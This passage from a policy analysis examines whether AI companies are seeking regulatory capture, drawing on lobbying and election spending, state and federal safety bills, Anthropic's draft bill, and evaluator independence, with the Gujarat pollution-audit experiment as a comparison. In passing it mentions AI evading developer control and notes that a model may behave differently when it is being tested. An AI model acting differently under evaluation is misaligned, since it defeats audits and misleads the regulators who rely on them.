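2. Government agencies or authorised outside bodies would test and audit models, with the power to block any that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators, as Amodei had proposed in September.
4. A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could take over the work of building its successor, in order to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI builds better AI without people in control.
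5. Regulators could stop the training or release of a model that passed certain levels of capability without safeguards to match.

The fourth and fifth principles go well beyond the June essay, which concerned testing and release. Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily, partly by delaying the training of its next model. It has also adopted a trial waiting period of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period it wants the law to impose. A sceptic could say Anthropic is stricter with others than with itself. Amodei could answer that a long wait is practical only if competitors have to wait too.

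Anthropic also opposed the ban on state laws. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei still opposes broad preemption and presents his five principles as a minimum. Mowshowitz thinks even the standards Anthropic offers as a model for the industry are "woefully inadequate".

This record, at least since 2025, is hard to reconcile with weak-rule capture, in which companies seek lenient rules for themselves. It is consistent with sincere concern and with entry-barrier capture, in which companies seek rules that keep out competitors, though the evidence for entry-barrier capture is mixed. A company seeking such a barrier would be unlikely to have asked California to soften SB 1047 or to have supported SB 53's exemption for smaller firms. Opposing federal preemption is ambiguous, because complying with fifty sets of state rules costs a small company proportionately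 more than a large one unless each state exempts it. The wording of a bill, such as the legislative proposal on model testing that Anthropic published with the June essay, would be better evidence than the essays.

### The other large companies

Microsoft's position changed in nearly the same way as OpenAI's. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, proposed a new agency and licences both for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Two years later the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the ban on state laws. Minkin's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* also describes the ban as "heavily backed by Big Tech". The ban contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws it would have suspended. This combination of a public request for licences and a private request for a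 decade without state regulation is what we would expect to see in weak-rule capture.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate. Google nevertheless opposed SB 1047, and in 2023 it advised the US government to let existing agencies oversee AI in their own fields instead of creating a new regulator.

Meta has been more consistent because it never asked for licences. It opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would discourage developers from releasing open models. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed it. Meta called SB 53 a positive step, but only after it had become law.

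Nvidia makes chips, so most of these bills would affect it only through its customers. Jensen Huang said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt, and he favoured a single federal rule. Nvidia has lobbied on export controls, competition policy and quantum computing, according to Exame.

Elon Musk is the hardest to classify. He called SB 1047 a tough decision but said California should probably pass it, although it would have covered his own company, xAI. Musk had called for AI regulation for years before he founded xAI, but a developer trying to catch up might also welcome a law that slowed the leaders. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's AI code of practice and complained that other parts would harm innovation.

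| Company | Public position on regulation | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Ban on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licensing (May 2023); against prior approval (May 2025); binding federal limits (Nov 2026) | Sought lighter duties (2022); signed code (July 2025) | Opposed (Aug 2024) | Asked California to accept compliance with EU or federal rules instead (Aug 2025) | Sought relief from state laws (March 2025) |
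| Anthropic | Testing and auditing (July 2023); transparency (2025); mandatory testing (June 2026); limits on pace (Nov 2026) | Signed code (July 2025) | Sought a weaker bill (July 2024); cautiously favourable (Aug 2024) | Supported (Sept 2025) | Opposed (June 2025) |
| Microsoft | Licensing (May 2023) | Sought lighter duties (by 2023); signed code (July 2025) | – | – | Reportedly lobbied for it (June 2025) |
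| Google | AI needs regulation (2020); existing agencies should do it (2023) | Sought lighter duties (by 2023); signed code (July 2025) | Opposed (2024) | – | Reportedly lobbied for it (June 2025) |
| Meta | Defends open models (since 2023) | Refused to sign code (July 2025) | Opposed (2024) | Called it a positive step (Sept 2025) | Reportedly lobbied for it (June 2025) |
| Nvidia | Accepts some regulation (2026) | – | – | – | Favoured a single federal rule (Dec 2025) |
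| Musk's companies | AI needs regulation (since 2017); endorsed slowdown (Sept 2026) | xAI signed safety chapter only (July 2025) | Musk supported (Aug 2024) | – | – |

A dash means the company took no clear public position of its own, though it may have belonged to a trade association that did.

On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised at the White House to adopt internal controls, board supervision and outside audits, Infobae reports. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", meaning that it is not legally binding. A company could have signed it out of sincere concern, to get weak rules or merely to please the president.

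Opposing a bill does not prove that a company wants to protect its profits. Newsom, who had no AI company to defend, vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether anyone used them in risky settings. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. Meta's complaint about open models concerned a real difficulty, because a developer cannot recall a model's parameters after releasing them or control what other people do with them. And a company might sincerely think that fifty different state laws would produce a lot of paperwork and little safety. That argument would be more persuasive if the companies that supported the ban had made their support conditional on a strong federal law.

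### What they spend on lobbying

American law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The table's 2025 figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis of these reports by the political reform group Issue One, except for Anthropic's total, which comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The figures for the first half of 2026 combine first-quarter amounts from Tech Oversight Project's *653 Million in Campaign Contributions* with second-quarter amounts from Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington*.

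| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3m | $13.1m |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6m | $9.4m |
| Microsoft | $10.1m | $5.6m |
| Nvidia | $5.0m | $2.6m |
| Anthropic | $3.1m | $3.6m |
| OpenAI | $3.0m | $2.2m |
| X | $0.7m | $0.4m |

Lobbying spending has kept rising. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company, according to Infobae. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, more than any other large technology company. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the government watchdog POGO, puts the combined third-quarter spending of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at $7.5 million, although the three amounts above add up to only $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to differences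 in accounting. The sources also differ on Nvidia's total for 2025, which Infobae gives as $6 million, about $1 million more than Issue One does.

In 2025 the three companies in the table that reportedly lobbied for the ban on state laws spent a combined $53 million on lobbying, about 17 times as much as Anthropic. But Meta and Google also lobby about children's safety, privacy and antitrust, so only part of that money went on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from work related to AI in 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Google were the biggest spenders.

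Exame points out that companies name the subjects they discussed in these disclosures but don't have to state which side they took. Anthropic's third-quarter report, for example, lists the AI provisions of a children's online safety bill, export controls on chips, and a proposal to make data centres pay electricity costs that now fall on households. Joseph Hoefer, an executive at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, examined second-quarter spending for *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*. He said Anthropic had concentrated on export controls and safety standards, and OpenAI on copyright, energy and infrastructure. He thought Anthropic's choice made sense because a government order had led it to shut down two of its models in June. He described the companies as having "different exposure buying down different risks". In his view, both were protecting their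 businesses, even though Anthropic was asking for stricter safety standards.

### What they spend on elections

Companies and their executives have put far more into the 2026 midterm elections than into lobbying. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors. The money went to super PACs, which may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates, and to groups that do not disclose their donors.

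Most of the money went to two opposing networks. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Federal election filings show $125 million in donations to it, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are among the other large donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that Leading the Future's affiliated non-profit has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan to preempt state AI laws.

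Public First, the rival network, supports stronger safeguards. Scripps News reports that the network's Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That share, about $40 million, is some seven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million and that Anthropic gave its money on condition that it not be spent on elections. The condition may mean less than it appears to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's other work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

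Meta concentrated on the states, where legislators have written most American AI laws. It announced $20 million for a committee in California and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The committees may have spent less than Meta set aside.

Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Sledge analyzed the filings and found that two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores. Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th district. Stan's figures for Bores are slightly higher in total, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against him and Public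 First spending about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

In that race, the most expensive contest, the side that wanted regulation spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Leading the Future also gained little by defeating Bores if his replacement holds similar views, though it may have wanted to influence other legislators. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argued that the network meant to "intimidate" lawmakers out of supporting AI safety at all. If she is right, the network's success would be hard to measure, because it would consist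 of bills that nobody introduced.

Leading the Future openly states its aims, which fit weak-rule capture, but many of its advertisements do not mention them. The Los Angeles Times describes a strategy, borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, of running advertisements about immigration or the economy that may never mention AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, says that the network also passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules. A sincere safety advocate and a company seeking a barrier to entry would both pay for what Public First funds, so its spending does not show which motive is behind it.

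Leading the Future shows intent and action by Carpenter and Moss's standard, but not much effect. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. In its largest competitive race, for the Senate in South Carolina, it spent $4.8 million on a Republican who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In September, Brockman had backed out of giving another $25 million, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

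Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, and they expect states to move faster than Congress. Companies that dislike state laws therefore have more reason to want federal preemption, but from January they will have to seek it from a Democratic Congress, which may demand strict federal rules in return.

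## Whom would the proposed rules bind, and who would check compliance?

Most AI safety laws apply only above a compute threshold, and several add a test of cost or revenue, so readers can look for an entry barrier in the laws' definitions. The table covers California's vetoed SB 1047 and milder SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as amended, and the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

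| Law | Training compute | Cost or revenue | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Training cost above $100m | Write and follow a safety plan; be able to shut the model down; report incidents within 72 hours | Yearly audit by a private auditor |
| SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Full duties only above $500m in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | None |
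| RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | $500m in annual revenue | Much the same as SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours | A state office oversees developers; no audit |
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Test the model; reduce serious risks; report incidents; guard against theft | The European Commission may test models itself |

The SB 53 exemption that Amodei cites in his defence is not quite complete, because a smaller company that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must still publish a brief report on it and tell the state about serious incidents. But it does not need a safety framework, and the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. According to Lawfare, startups also dispute whether such revenue thresholds spare them in practice.

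California's legislators loosened SB 53 for companies of every size. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, and in the same set of changes they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The higher threshold relieved mid-sized companies, which is the opposite of what a firm seeking an entry barrier would want, and the largest companies no longer faced the audits. If anyone captured SB 53, the result looks more like weak rules than a market closed to new competitors.

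Congress has also been moving toward exempting small firms. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but applies a revenue test even to the lighter duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also allow penalties of up to $1 million a day, which only a large company could pay for long.

### How soon would a startup cross the line?

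The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP no longer covers only a few leading developers. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model above it. By June 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, had counted more than 30 from 12 developers. Far fewer had passed 10²⁶. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. All these figures are estimates, because developers seldom publish how much computation they used, and the 2025 count is certainly too low by now.

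Suppose a startup's largest training run to date used 10²⁴ FLOP, and the compute for its largest run quadruples every year. After *t* years, its largest run uses 10²⁴ × 4ᵗ FLOP. That reaches 10²⁵ FLOP when 4ᵗ = 10, after log 10 ÷ log 4, or about 1.7 years, and 10²⁶ FLOP when 4ᵗ = 100, after about 3.3 years.

Many venture-backed startups could afford the 10²⁵ run, which would cost about $14 million if a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. At the same speed and price, the 10²⁶ run would cost about $139 million.

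If the startup sold its model in Europe, it would take on the AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models in less than two years, whatever its income. Under SB 53 it would have no duties until the fourth year, and then only the light ones unless its revenue had passed $500 million. SB 1047 would have been stricter. It had no revenue test, and a $139 million run exceeds its cost threshold, so the startup would have needed a full safety plan and a yearly audit before it had earned anything. The 2024 a16z interview *SB 1047* therefore had a point in opposing the bill's compute threshold, although a startup that can spend $139 million on one training run is not a small business.

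If the price of computing halved, the same training run would cost about $70 million, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. As computing gets cheaper, a cost threshold exempts larger training runs, while a fixed threshold for the number of operations covers models that cost less and less to train.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill, which is better evidence of what the company wants than its comments on other people's bills. On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic's representatives had been showing the draft to lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A spokesperson said the draft represented the company's *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations Anthropic (2026) published in June.

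The framework covers a developer only if it trains models above 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic is now asking for a compute threshold ten times lower than SB 53's 10²⁶, which it called "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed that law in 2025. The spending test also covers laboratories that have billions from investors but nothing to sell, which escape SB 53's full duties. Both someone worried about safety and someone worried about a rich new rival would want to cover such a laboratory.

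The draft differs from the framework in several ways.

| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research that worsens the other three | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model evading its developer's control |
| Grounds for stopping a model | A significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards; missing reports; a poor or obstructed evaluation | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
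| Who may act | A government agency, directly or through a court | The Commerce Department alone, by asking a federal judge in Washington |
| State laws | Stay in force unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Give way on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| Evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; perhaps licences, pooled funding and random assignment | Register with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result |

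Nearly every change makes the law easier on large developers. The framework had left some of these choices open. For example, it listed enforcement through the courts as one of several ways to stop officials from abusing their power. But it also set a condition for overriding state laws, and the draft does not meet that condition.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's SB 53, where they define the kind of catastrophe that a developer must plan for and report on. The draft makes them a condition for stopping a model, and also requires the risk to be imminent. A threshold that works well for planning and reporting may be much too high for deciding when a court can step in. Suppose tests showed that a model could help someone disable a chain of hospitals within weeks, causing perhaps 20 deaths and $300 million in damage. The Commerce Department could not use the bill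 to stop it. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) makes this objection, and adds that fraud carried out with AI would not count at all.

*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, states that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused damage on that scale. The bill concerns risks, so the government could act before such damage occurred. However, a judge deciding whether a billion-dollar catastrophe was imminent would have no precedent to go by.

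Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, found more obstacles in the bill. The department would have to show in detail that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, the court would not have to defer to that finding, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. States would lose the power to suspend a model themselves. Calvin concluded that the bill would protect the public less against catastrophe than existing law does.

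### Too broad or too weak?

David Sacks attacked the draft the day after the leak. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. He was objecting to the 10²⁵ compute threshold. The startup in the example above would cross it in 1.7 years, with a training run that cost $14 million, so his criticism is fair when applied to the compute threshold alone.

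Sacks's argument fails if the bill keeps the framework's other tests. The same startup could train models above 10²⁵ FLOP for years without earning $500 million from AI or spending $1 billion a year on research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the combined thresholds would catch only a small number of developers. But if Anthropic left the size tests out of the bill, Sacks is right, and the company removed the protection for startups that Amodei cites when people accuse him of regulatory capture.

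Safety advocates had the opposite complaint. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic was using the last weeks of a Republican Congress to trade away important state laws for some transparency and little enforcement. He thought the company was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. He accused its policy team of putting the business ahead of safety.

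He and others compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced on 23 July, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker in two important respects. It gave officials almost no power to write detailed rules and less power to shut a model down in an emergency. He preferred Anthropic's bill on other points, because it kept auditors on permanently and gave them better access to information.

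Bullock also defended Anthropic, arguing that the powers it had weakened are the ones that a president hostile to a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Anthropic has reason to worry about such abuse after the June order that took its most advanced models out of use for nearly three weeks. A company that believed its own warnings might still want a judge to check the White House's power over it. But that check would protect OpenAI and Elon Musk's company equally well, and Anthropic says that a careless rival could cause a disaster. The draft suggests that in October Anthropic feared the government more than it feared a careless rival.

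Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, made the most damaging criticism by comparing the draft with Anthropic's own framework. The framework says that Congress should not override state law without a "rigorous federal regime that meets or exceeds the strongest measures" it proposes. Bores pointed out that the draft was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not have overridden any of them. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts from a clear statement of the public interest, which Anthropic had itself supplied four months earlier. Its bill then departed from that statement, mostly in the industry's favour. That is better evidence of attempted weak-rule capture than anything Sacks has produced for an entry barrier, although a company might also weaken a bill to get it through a divided Congress.

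Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his reply. Cimino said the draft translated the framework for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic wanted. He said any override of state law should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that the company would rewrite the override to keep a role for states in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut a model down. He said the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds did not affect companies' liability or the government's other powers, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. He also promised proposals to stop companies from choosing the most lenient auditor, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта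 об ИИ после критики* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

Cimino conceded less on the power to stop a model. He compared it with the power to act on urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and said that courts should guard against its abuse, though the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever can. Mowshowitz answered that those are ordinary dangers whose harms can be weighed against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He thought the government should stop the model first and argue in court afterwards. That would better protect the public in a real emergency, but it would give the company less protection if the alarm proved false.

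Mowshowitz thought a later response from Amodei was better, but wrote in *AI #191* that the situation "remains troubling". By 30 November Amodei was publicly asking for more than the October draft contained, including a power to halt training. Criticism had evidently changed Anthropic's position. This suggests that the industry had not captured the process, since an industry that had would not usually need to rewrite its bill within a week because a newsletter writer and a few lawyers objected.

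### Evaluators whom developers choose and pay

SB 53 relies on developers to describe their own precautions truthfully. Outsiders can check whether a company has published what it should, and in July 2026 Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported that SpaceXAI's latest model release may have violated the law. But outsiders cannot tell from a published document whether the tests behind it were any good. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes in its analysis of SB 813 that California still has no audit requirement. That bill would create a state commission to set standards for AI auditors.

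Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires the largest developers to hire outside auditors to check that they follow their own safety policies. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes this as a sign that they did not expect compliance to be burdensome. They may be right, since a company can fully follow its policy even if the policy is weak. A Massachusetts proposal would have independent evaluators assess the models themselves for catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic disagrees with other large technology companies about the proposal, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

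Anthropic's draft would also require regular evaluations. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The developer could pay them, so long as the fee did not depend on what they found. This condition would not fully protect their independence, because an evaluator who reports unfavorable findings may still lose next year's contract.

Bullock thought it "kind of wild" that the draft did not require evaluators to hold a government licence. He argued that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer laboratories the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic might trust itself to choose well, he said, but he asked whether it trusted OpenAI to do the same. The FRONTIER Act would have a new Commerce Department official license and oversee evaluators, and would give that official 180 days to write the rules for doing so, according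 to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

Anthropic recognized the problem in its June framework, which has a passage on "evaluator shopping". It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high, and that a common industry fund pay them. The October draft followed neither suggestion. Some of this reluctance dates back to SB 1047, which in its final form would have let a state agency set binding requirements for private auditors. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) shows that Amodei listed this power among his concerns, though he acknowledged that it could produce well-defined standards if the state used it well.

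In practice, Anthropic now chooses its own evaluator. It is giving a team from METR "employee-like access" to its systems. This access is very useful because a team working inside the company can see things that an outsider with a list of questions would miss. But the access depends on the company's goodwill, and critics object to funding ties between evaluators and Anthropic's backers.

OpenAI's proposal for federal law would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government agency, to evaluate each frontier model before release. As a government evaluator, the agency would not have to please a customer. But it could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology, which annotates the proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out that the requirement would therefore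 be only as strong as the agency's staff and tools. A developer that wanted weak rules could support the plan and then lobby for a small agency budget.

### What pollution audits in Gujarat suggest

Economists have run an experiment on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some factories but not others.

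The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants to follow new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers then repeated some of the measurements to check whether the auditors had told the truth, and in the second year auditors earned more if they had been accurate. The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

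Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust from chimneys), but independent measurements put the share at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the problem was not just a few dishonest people.

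These results weaken the case for the evaluation clause in Anthropic's draft, under which companies would choose and pay their own auditors. The experiment removed both practices. The results support the suggestions in Anthropic's June framework. But Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeated measurements. A law that copied only central payment might achieve much less.

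AI models are also harder to audit than chimney emissions. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again to check the first reading, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and the model may behave differently when it is being tested. A regulator therefore could not reward accuracy as easily. Random assignment also requires enough good evaluators, and very few organisations can test a frontier model properly. An evaluator embedded in a company needs months to learn how it works, so frequent reassignment would waste much of that knowledge. A regulator could avoid this by assigning each evaluator for a fixed term, such as two years, during which the company could not dismiss it.

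Honest reports also need to have consequences. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because the regulator could punish those with very high readings. Under Anthropic's draft, the department that received an honest evaluator's report would then have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. If the department seldom succeeded, developers would have little reason to fear a truthful evaluation, whoever paid for it.

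American AI developers are about to hire outside auditors, though no federal law requires them to. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies behind September's voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before those standards are set. A company that dislikes its auditor's findings can look for another auditor.

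## What have studies of industry influence on AI policy found?

Researchers who study the industry's influence on AI policy have mostly found companies arguing for lighter rules, whereas critics of Anthropic and OpenAI usually accuse them of seeking strict rules that would keep out competitors. The researchers have learned a good deal about how companies try to persuade officials, but much less about whether this changed any law.

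### What policy experts feared in 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, before anyone was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, four experts from European organisations, and six people or teams from American think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation.

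Most of these experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. A think tank executive said that AI developers were not yet trying to use policy to keep competitors out because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. An economist said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost alone would keep newcomers out. The third, a former congressional staffer, said that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, which would raise its competitors' costs but not its own.

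The choice of interviewees probably affected this result. Wei and colleagues contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. That excluded both OpenAI's lobbyists and the founders of small AI developers, who would be the first to notice a barrier to entry. In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts said regulation should prevent harm, and people with that goal will naturally worry more about weak rules than strict ones.

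The interviewees also looked at a list of ways in which industries influence policy, and said which mattered most in AI:

| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems and remedies and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, jobs and access to computing | 10 |
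| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts about AI systems | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

These numbers show how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how much influence it had. In one example, companies told officials that regulation would make America lose its race with China. In another, an AI ethics researcher said police and military uses of AI went unnoticed because of the attention given to text and image generators, which resembles the distraction argument. Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who joined the AI developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from duties under the EU's AI Act.

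Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warned that saying so would be premature.

AI developers have gained large revenues since these interviews, so the think tank executive's reason for dismissing entry barriers no longer holds. Interviewees described political donations as important in only four interviews, and the industry has since put more than $180 million into the 2026 elections. In 2024 no interviewee thought companies were trying to shape the institutions that would oversee them, but Anthropic's draft bill sets out who would evaluate its models and who could stop them.

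The experts' fear of weak rules has also gained support. *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that much of the industry fought SB 1047 even though the bill covered only a narrow class of models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* relays a report that Trump officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills. The administration then considered having the government review powerful models before release, and discussed a working group of officials and technology executives to examine how. Such a group could lead to either form of capture, by recommending weak reviews or reviews that only large companies could afford.

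### How companies argue for lighter rules

A team at the AI Accountability Lab, led by the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, identified 27 mechanisms of industry capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances.

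The most common mechanisms were influencing public debate and evading the law. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17% of the articles and relied on contentious interpretations of them in 14%. These cases concerned antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law, so many had little to do with new AI safety rules. In 49 articles, the researchers also found arguments that served to justify capture, mainly by calling for weaker rules. The most frequent was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest.

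The study has no category for talk of existential risk, although its sample includes the weeks in 2023 when Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis were arguing about whether such talk was a lobbying tactic. The closest category is "hyping technologies", which means promoting what AI can do without good evidence. Another category covers companies playing down the harm AI might cause, but none covers exaggerating it, so the study can't show how often companies use fear to win favourable rules.

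The results also depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They took 25 from a collection they had shared among themselves because the articles concerned capture. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around AI summits and the AI Act negotiations.

| Mechanism or argument | Researchers' own collection | Reuters search |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
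| Officials moving between government and industry | 24% | 5% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| Red tape | 28% | 11% |
| Competitiveness | 24% | 8% |

Lobbying appeared about 13 times as often in the researchers' own collection as in the Reuters articles. Even the Reuters figures don't show how common each mechanism is, since lobbyists seldom tell reporters about their meetings. The search may also have overstated lawbreaking, because "antitrust" was one of the words the researchers used to select headlines.

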